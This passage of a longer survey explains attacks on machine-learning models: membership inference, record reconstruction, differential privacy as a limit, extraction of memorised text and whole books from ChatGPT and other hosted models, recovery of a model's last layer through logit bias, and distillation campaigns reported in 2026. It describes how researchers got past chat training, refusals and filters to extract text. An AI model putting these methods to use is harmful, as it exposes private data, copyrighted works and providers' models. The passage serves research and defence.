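In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with its training data and the order in which the model saw it. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, which comes before it learns to follow instructions, and replaced some of the data with new documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and predictability, and randomly chose one from each pair to include. They used the institute's own model for comparison, because it had seen the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

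In the main comparison of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, training on a document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. In 85% of pairs, the included document gained more probability than its partner. But with 1% false positives allowed, an attacker who compared the target with its twin found only 3.8% of the included documents. A refined score that accounted for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%.

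The results depended heavily on how closely the comparison model resembled the target:

| Comparison model | AUC | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | not given |
| The public version from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

This is good evidence that practising on a substitute helps, since 0.745 is far better than 0.519 and the third model is a separate training run. But the third model came from the institute itself and was trained on exactly the right data. An outsider would have to reconstruct that data, and would have little information to work from if the developer keeps it secret. The attacker also needs the probability of every token in the document, which requires either the model's weights or a service that reports these probabilities.

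The last column is about whether a whole collection was in the training data. With the twin and 13 matched pairs, the test detects training on the collection four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Chance affects each document differently, so averaging over documents reduces its effect in a way that repeating queries can't. A publisher may therefore be able to show that a model was trained on its archive, even if it can't show this for any particular article.

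Repetition made records easier to detect here as well. For scientific papers from arXiv, the share detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough, because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. After later training to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Tests confounded by date or topic

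Some attacks on language models have reportedly reached an AUC of around 0.8 without shadow models. According to Hayes and colleagues, these results came from tests that counted texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. An article about an election held after the cut-off is then easy to classify from its subject alone. Banaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which simple classifiers that did not use the model beat the best published attacks on several such tests.

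Most of the apparent success of membership inference attacks disappears when members and non-members come from the same source, as in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Even subtle differences between the two groups can make an attack look more successful than it is. In one comparison, Banaei and colleagues trained on papers converted from LaTeX source files, while the matched papers they held out came from PDF files. The twin model, which had trained on neither group, separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. This fell to about 0.48 when the researchers scored both groups in the same format.

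Topic is also a problem, because training on some arXiv papers makes all arXiv papers more predictable. For papers the model had never seen, this increase in predictability was almost twice the increase a paper got from being in the training data itself. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Using more papers would make the wrong answer more certain, just as more traces did for templates on a chip whose signal had shifted.

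An attack that performs near chance may be missing evidence that a record was in the training data. Without a comparison model, none of the scores that Banaei and colleagues tried had an AUC above 0.566, even though the documents had left a measurable trace.

### Membership as proof

An author who accuses a company of training on their book has to show that a model that hadn't trained on it would be unlikely to give the same score. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues that Hayes and colleagues cite, argues that these attacks can't show this. The false-positive rate is how often models that never trained on the book, but are otherwise like the target, would be wrongly flagged as having trained on it. To measure it, the author would need either the rest of the company's data, to train such models, or other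 books that the company left out and that don't differ from this one in any relevant way. Without either, a figure such as 0.1% rests on an assumption about the training data.

Some tests, however, don't need this knowledge. Because coin tosses decided which documents were included in the OLMo experiment, those documents differ from their partners only by chance, whatever else was in the training data. An author can arrange something similar before publication. They could write 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, publish one at random and keep the others secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published version would have only a one in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others. Researchers have tested planted text of this kind under names such as copyright traps and data watermarks. It only protects works that their owners prepared in advance, though, and the effect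 of a single copy may be too small to detect.

Membership is also hard to define for text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* points out that a document can be absent from the training data even though much of its wording appears in other documents. A paraphrase in the training data can also contain sensitive information without matching the original. Correctly determining whether the exact text was included may therefore not tell an author or patient what they want to know.

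### Reconstructing the one missing record

A membership attacker already has the record. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who lacks the record but has the model's weights and every other record in the training data. Hardly any attacker has this much information, but the paper examines this worst case because a defence that stops this attacker also stops those who know less.

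For simple models, the attack is a short calculation. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Suppose one predicts an illness from age alone. Each record's error is the predicted probability minus the true answer, which is 0 or 1. In the basic version of this model, training ends when the errors add up to zero and the errors, each multiplied by the person's age, also add up to zero.

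The attacker calculates both sums for the records they know. If the errors add up to −0.2, the missing record's error must be 0.2. If the errors multiplied by age add up to −9, the missing record must contribute 9, so the person's age is 9 / 0.2 = 45. The positive error also shows that the person didn't have the illness.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network that takes the target's weights as input and outputs the missing record. This second network learns from models whose last record is known. The attacker can produce them by training models on the known records plus one record of their choice, so this is again a profile built from practice models. The reconstructions closely matched the training records, which shows that ordinary networks can store enough information about a single record to reconstruct it.

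### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits both membership inference and reconstruction. It is a property of the training method. To achieve it, developers usually limit how far any one record can change the weights in each training step and add random noise to the changes. The method satisfies the definition with strength $\varepsilon$ if, for any two sets of training data that differ in one record and any set of possible outcomes,

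$$\Pr[\text{outcome with the record}] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome without the record}]$$

The outcome can be any event that depends on the trained model, including the event that an attack answers "member". With the record in the data, the probability of this answer is the attack's true-positive rate. Without it, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore

$$\text{true-positive rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

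With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27% of members. The attack in the worked example found 1.8%, which would be impossible for a model trained in this way. The limit holds however many shadow models the attacker trains, however often they query the target, and even if they know all the other records. No defence against measuring a chip comes with a comparable guarantee. (Many practical methods satisfy a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small constant to the limit.)

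The guarantee covers one copy of a record in one training run. If the same record appears three times, the factor $e^{1}$ becomes $e^{3}$, and the limit rises from 0.27% to 2%. Training a second model on the same data also weakens the guarantee, because the attacker has two results to combine.

A larger $\varepsilon$ allows a more accurate model but weakens the privacy guarantee. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the formula gives a limit of almost 300%, which rules out nothing. The attacks may still fail in practice, and Carlini and colleagues report preliminary evidence that noise too weak to give a meaningful guarantee can still stop their attack.

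Reconstruction is easier to prevent than membership inference, because the attacker has to pick the right record from many possibilities. With a million equally likely candidates, an $\varepsilon$ of 5 limits the chance of naming the right one to about 148 in a million. The same $\varepsilon$ would let a membership attack find up to 15% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Balle and colleagues found that differential privacy could stop their reconstruction attacks at settings that hardly reduced the model's usefulness.

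## Training text reproduced by hosted language models

Membership inference and reconstruction both infer information about the training data from a model's behaviour. With a language model, the attacker may not need to infer anything, because the model is trained on text and outputs text, so it can reproduce a passage that it has memorised closely enough.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) counts training data as memorised when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. It distinguishes this from extraction, where a user deliberately makes the model produce the copy, and from regurgitation, where the model produces the copy regardless of the user's intent. Memorisation happens during training, but refusals and filters can stop memorised text from reaching a user, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the model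 hasn't memorised the text.

### Exact matches, near matches and repeated attempts

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). The model picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same output.

This test can miss text that the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage for which the open model Pythia 12B ranked the right token first for 36 steps in a row, then second at the next step. Always taking the top choice therefore made the output diverge from the passage. Many deployed models instead pick at random among the likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Under that rule, Pythia produced the whole passage in 16.2% of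 attempts.

A more informative measure is therefore the probability that the passage appears in a single attempt. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

Researchers who can see these probabilities can calculate $p$ without generating any text. This value shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.5%.

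The chance that a passage fails to appear in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. To see it at least once with probability $q$, an attacker needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For a passage that appears 1% of the time and a 90% chance of success, this is log 0.1 / log 0.99, or 229.1, so the attacker needs 230 attempts. The average wait is 100 attempts, but 37% of attackers who stopped there would have nothing.

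One success in 230 attempts may be enough when the secret is a phone or card number, because an attacker can often check those by other means, as Hayes and colleagues point out. An attacker who can't check has up to 230 different answers and no way to choose between them.

Exact matching also rejects a passage if one comma has changed. A near-match test allows a limited number of differences, but requires summing the probabilities of a huge number of slightly different versions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to calculate a lower bound on this sum with much less computation than repeated sampling.

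### Repetition, model size and context

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what makes memorisation more likely. They tested the GPT-Neo models, whose training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. This let them count how often each test passage occurred in the data. They found that:

- a model ten times as large reproduced an additional 19 percentage points of the test passages;
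- passages with more copies in the data were more likely to come out, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies;
- the largest model completed 33% of passages when given the 50 tokens before them, and 65% when given 450.

The researchers deliberately filled this sample with repeated text, so the percentages are far higher than they would be for the whole Pile. They estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

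Larger models are also better at guessing, which could explain part of the effect. GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on other data, served as a control. It completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Memorisation is hard to rule out because a model may reproduce a passage only when given a long stretch of the text before it. This need for context also limits what an attacker gains, since an attacker who needs 450 tokens of a document to obtain the next 50 must already have most of it.

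### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The first large demonstration was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). The researchers generated 600,000 text samples with GPT-2 and inspected 1,800 of them, according to a summary quoted in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (2021). Of these, 604 contained text copied verbatim from the training data, which OpenAI helped to confirm. One included a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Some passages each appeared in only one training document, although a document could repeat the same text many times.

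The researchers chose the 1,800 by looking for text to which GPT-2 gave unusually high probability. Probability alone is a poor guide, because a language model also gives high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100. Most of their rankings therefore compared GPT-2's probability with a second measure, such as another language model's probability. Another model will also give the list of numbers high probability, but not a stranger's fax number. This comparison is the closest these studies come to a profile. The second model serves the same purpose as the shadow models trained without a record in membership inference, but the attacker doesn't have to train it or know whether any example was in the training data.

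*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), explains why attacks like this one had found so little, when tests that supplied genuine training text suggested that models memorised about 1% of their data. The main reason was that attackers, who checked candidates by hand with web searches, couldn't recognise their successes. Nasr and colleagues ran a similar attack on open models and checked the output automatically against the training data. From a billion tokens of output per model, they found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised strings of 50 tokens.

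The researchers then tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Only 0.02% of its output in an ordinary test was copied text, so it appeared much safer. But OpenAI had trained it to behave as a chat assistant, and once the researchers got around that training, it emitted memorised text about 150 times as often. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The output included personal details of dozens of people.

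OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of text from public collections and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from quotations, news articles written after those collections shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with them, so a chance match of 50 is very unlikely. The researchers told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their attack didn't work on the other hosted models they tried.

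### Whole books in open-weight models

An average rate of 1% could mean that a model retains a little of everything or all of a few works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books one at a time. They could calculate the probability of every passage because they used 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training.

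At every tenth character of each book, they calculated the probability that the model, given 50 tokens from the book, would produce exactly the next 50. The table gives the share of a book covered by passages above each of two probability thresholds.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
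| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

All three models had trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books.

To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to their 0.1% cut-off. For one of these novels, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion.

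Extracting a book 50 tokens at a time is of little use to someone who doesn't already have half the text. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. However, the researchers controlled how the model chose its tokens, which customers of hosted models usually can't do.

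### Books from hosted models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried the same with four hosted models, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They supplied a sentence or two from the start of each book, then asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request, but with the other two models they had to get past refusals or filters.

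For output this long they needed a tolerant but strict measure. They looked for runs of words that appeared in the same order in the book and in the output, joined runs separated by small gaps, and discarded any stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch, in words | Cost of the continuation |
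|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but these cases were exceptional. Most experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and the attack on one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step with all four models. The attack also failed, as expected, on a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

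Each row of the table is a single run, and the researchers chose different settings for each model to get as much text as they could, so the table doesn't rank the models. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. A more intensive attempt, which started afresh from the first sentence of each chapter, recovered more text. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

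The researchers informed the four providers on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, and Ahmed and colleagues mention no reply from xAI. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though nothing indicates that the report was the reason. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day waiting period ended on December 9.

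The effort needed to extract a work from a model may matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than 100 pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. They expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that standard, a book that a model reproduces on request is a very different case from one that takes thousands of attempts to extract.

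### Profiling and proof

An attacker can interpret a chatbot's text without the profile that a power reading requires. The attacks on ChatGPT and the four hosted models needed only a customer's ordinary access, and none involved a labelled copy of the target.

Text extracted from a chatbot is harder to verify than a recovered cipher key, which an attacker can test by decrypting a message. Someone who gets a plausible confidential memo out of a chatbot can't easily tell whether it came from the training data or was made up. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and followed much of the plot, but no passage was close enough to the novel to count as a reproduction. A reader without the book could have mistaken it for the real text.

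The researchers therefore confirm their results against text they already have. The 10,000 passages from ChatGPT are a minimum, and the count leaves out any private document that isn't in the public collections. Disclosing those documents would do the most harm. The book experiments measure what a model has retained. They don't demonstrate the theft of an unknown secret, and Cooper and colleagues remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

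An attacker could still use one model to decide what to look for in another. Ahmed and colleagues did this by choosing mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They extracted *Harry Potter* and *1984* from Claude as well, so choosing books this way may have helped. But they didn't try a comparable set of books that Llama had not memorised, and both titles are so famous that anyone might have started with them even without Llama's results.

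The open-weight results suggest that such predictions are unreliable. Three models of similar size had almost certainly all trained on *The Alchemist*, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49.1% of it, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B had memorised 3.9% and 5.8%.

Memorisation does carry over between models for text that many developers have probably collected many times. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations found across the internet. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama that one of the books quoted. Two chips of the same type leak in similar ways because they share a design, but two language models reproduce the same passage mainly because they share training data.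 Practising on one model therefore tells an attacker little about a document that only the other model's developer had.

### Removing duplicates and filtering output

Since repetition increases memorisation, developers can delete duplicates before training. In a 2022 paper, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained with and without this step. Deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because it missed near-identical copies. Differential privacy is also weakest for heavily repeated text.

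Careful selection of data may do more to prevent models from reproducing their training text. OPT's developers removed duplicates from its training data, which overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced less of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. However, some of the Pile was missing from OPT's data, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference this explained.

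Providers can also act after training, by teaching the model to refuse or by filtering its output for protected text. The experiments with books show that these measures were uneven in 2025. Ahmed and colleagues often made hundreds of requests for more of the same book before anything stopped them, if anything did. A filter needs a list of texts to protect and must recognise copies with small changes.

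Refusals and filters don't remove memorised text from a model's weights, so a later change to the model can expose it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 books and concluded that additional training can reactivate word-for-word recall in models that normally refuse to recite long excerpts.

Limiting the number of requests makes rare passages harder to obtain. If a passage appears 1% of the time, cutting the attempts from 230 to ten lowers the chance of seeing it from 90% to just under 10%. But the limit only restrains people who are trying to extract the passage. If a million users each happened to enter the preceding text once, about 10,000 of them would receive the passage.

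## Copying a hosted model from its answers

A hosted model's answers depend on its weights, so they carry information about both the model and its training text. An attacker can treat the answers as equations and solve for the weights, or train another model to give similar answers.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of numbers, called the hidden vector, into a much longer list of logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in length to recover information about the layer from a model's answers. The layer computes

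$$z = W v$$

where $v$ is the hidden vector, $z$ is the list of logits and $W$ is a matrix of weights. The number of entries in $v$ is the model's width.

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs and a width of two. Its last layer turns the hidden numbers $a$ and $b$ into the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
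| Second | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 0 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is twice the first plus the second. Any further list will also be a combination of the first two, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The logits therefore lie on a two-dimensional plane inside a four-dimensional space. The attacker finds the width by collecting lists until new ones stop adding a dimension. In a real model, rounding means that new lists only approximately match combinations of earlier ones, but this point is still easy to see. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, it appeared after slightly more than 2,048 lists.

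The plane also reveals a lot about $W$ but doesn't determine $W$ completely. Suppose the hidden numbers for the first prompt were 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, and the layer computed half their sum, half their difference, the first number and the second number. The logits would still be 2, 1, 3 and 1. The two versions of the model can produce matching logits on every prompt, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart.

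In general, the attacker recovers $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown square matrix that mixes the hidden numbers. The smallest LLaMA model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so $W$ has about 131 million entries and $G$ about 17 million. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in theory halve the number of unknowns, but they have no efficient way to do it. They also prove that logits alone can't reveal $W$ exactly in a transformer with the usual shortcuts between layers, which most language models have.

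"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" first tests its method on six open models. For five of them, the estimated width is within one dimension of the true value. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the estimate is 757 instead of 768, which is right in a sense, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

### Five OpenAI models

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned the full list of logits. Some returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. They also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers use to steer a model's output. The researchers could combine the two features to reconstruct the full list, apart from a constant added to every logit.

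OpenAI gave them permission to test five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

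OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers recovered the last layer's weights only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. The typical error in a weight was below 0.001 once they had accounted for the unknown matrix $G$.

The attack did not recover any of the earlier layers, which make up most of a large model. The last layer holds about 2% of the weights in the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, and about 0.4% in the one with 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before, because the steps that produce the hidden vector are nonlinear. They also see no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, although the model's width gives a rough idea of its overall size.

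This attack has no profiling stage. The researchers used the open models to check their method, but they did not use those measurements to attack OpenAI's models. They relied on the fact that each of these models computes a long list of logits from a short hidden vector, whatever its weights. The attack therefore had no statistical model that could fail on a new target, as templates often did on a new chip.

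### Changes to the interfaces

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers say only that the changes were similar to defences they had proposed. One proposal was to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Another was to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. This would prevent the attack, but customers would lose some legitimate uses of logit bias.

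A provider could also disguise the width by adding random numbers to the hidden vector, with weights too small to affect the answers noticeably. In a test, this made the smallest GPT-2 model appear to have a width of 1,024.

Hiding the log-probabilities completely does not prevent the attack, but it makes the attack take about 15 times as many queries. With the top five log-probabilities, the researchers needed one query for every four logits. Without any, they needed 3.7 queries for each logit, and the result was somewhat less precise. All their attacks, including this one, relied on logit bias.

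A few log-probabilities can reveal something about how a service runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from a single request. Suppose a program rounds every logit to the nearest half. The formula for log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit, so a customer might see −0.7, −1.2 and −2.7, but the gaps between them are still multiples of a half. Real formats round in a more complicated way, but the same principle applies. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The format is a minor secret and doesn't reveal any weights.

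### Solving for every weight in a small network

Cryptographers can recover every layer of a small enough network. They became interested in the problem because networks resemble block ciphers. As *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) explains, both alternate linear and nonlinear steps, and in a ReLU network the only nonlinear step is ReLU.

A ReLU network's output changes at a constant rate until one of its neurons switches on or off. The earlier neuron, for example, has weights 3 and 1 and a bias of −4. If its second input is 1, its total is $3x - 3$, where $x$ is the first input. The output stays at 0 until $x$ reaches 1, then rises by 3 per unit. If the first input is 1 and the second varies, the output rises by 1 per unit after the bend. The slopes give the ratio of the weights, and the position of the bend then gives the bias. In a larger network,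 the attacker has to work out which bends belong to which neuron, recover the first layer, and then use it to analyse the next.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced the cryptographic version of this attack in 2020, for networks that reveal their logits. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that a 2024 method made the computation grow polynomially with network size, and that researchers recovered complete trained networks in 2026.

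The task is harder when the service returns only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", because the attacker can't see any slopes. They can still find the border between two labels, which runs straight and bends only where a neuron switches. From enough of these bends, the attacker can work out where the neuron switches, which in the example is the line $3x + y = 4$. But a neuron with weights of −3 and −1 and a bias of 4 switches on the same line and is active on the opposite side, so the attacker also has to determine the sign.

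The first label-only attack, in 2024, needed an exponential amount of computation to find the signs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced this to a polynomial amount in 2025, but in their tests on trained networks they read the networks' internal values directly, which an outside attacker can't do. A later demonstration ran the complete attack from labels alone, but on a network whose weights didn't come from training.

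Ito and colleagues found the signs by analysing the bends they had already collected. This let them recover trained networks from labels alone, which they believe nobody had done before for networks with several hidden layers. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and sorted small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 inputs made of random numbers, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures.

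They also tried the sign step on a much larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, and got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers. The test covered only this step of the attack. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes another improvement to the sign step.

These attacks depend on four assumptions that Ito and colleagues call standard:

- the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons;
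- they can enter any numbers they like, including ones that don't form a meaningful picture;
- the network calculates with high precision;
- it consists only of fully connected layers with ReLU.

Researchers have begun to relax some of these conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the first, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) mentions several attacks on convolutional networks, some of which need only labels. But the existing attacks need the raw outputs if the network uses max pooling, a common way to shrink images by keeping only the largest value in each window.

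The requirement for precision is also a serious limitation. The attacker has to locate bends accurately, and rounding blurs them.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for large language models. Carlini and colleagues point out that such models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input slightly to measure a slope. The models also use other activation functions and additional kinds of layers, return their outputs with limited precision, and are far larger than any network recovered in this way. The low cost of recovering ada's last layer therefore doesn't indicate how much it would cost to recover the rest.

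A physical signal makes much larger networks vulnerable to copying. Coqueret and colleagues copied a network with 1.7 million parameters by using a microcontroller's electromagnetic radiation to detect when a neuron's total input crossed zero. A customer of a hosted model doesn't have that signal. If the model returns only labels, the customer has to infer the crossings from bends in the boundary between labels.

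### Imitating the answers

Distillation avoids these obstacles because it doesn't require recovering the original weights. A developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar ones. The student can have a different architecture and far fewer weights. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

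If the teacher returns probabilities, the student can learn from a single answer that the teacher gives the first of two options a probability of 73%. Suppose the teacher instead returns only one option, picked at random in proportion to its probabilities. Over many answers it will pick the first option 73% of the time, but estimating that share with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,000 answers to the same question. In practice the student needs fewer answers to each question because it also learns from similar ones. Hiding the probabilities therefore increases the number of answers needed for imitation but doesn't prevent it.

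Distillation is a little like profiling because the attacker fits a statistical model to labelled examples. But in distillation the labels come from the target itself, and the attacker wants the fitted model rather than another secret it could help find. There is no practice device, so the attacker doesn't have to account for differences between one and the target. The fitted model may still give poor answers to questions unlike those the attacker asked the target.

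### The campaigns reported in 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use don't allow competitors to train models on their outputs without permission. Lawfare reports that in February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said others had been distilling their models. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

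The accusations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were higher again:

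| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals in the table cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also don't show how many examples any company trained on. According to Anthropic, for instance, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up data it had already collected.

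The US government made similar accusations. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

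China's foreign ministry responded the next day by urging the US to stop making "unfounded accusations" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. It also argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). With this second argument, the ministry disputes only that distilling American models is wrong, not that the companies did it. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times' request for comment when the newspaper covered the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

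### Who sent the requests, and what they gained

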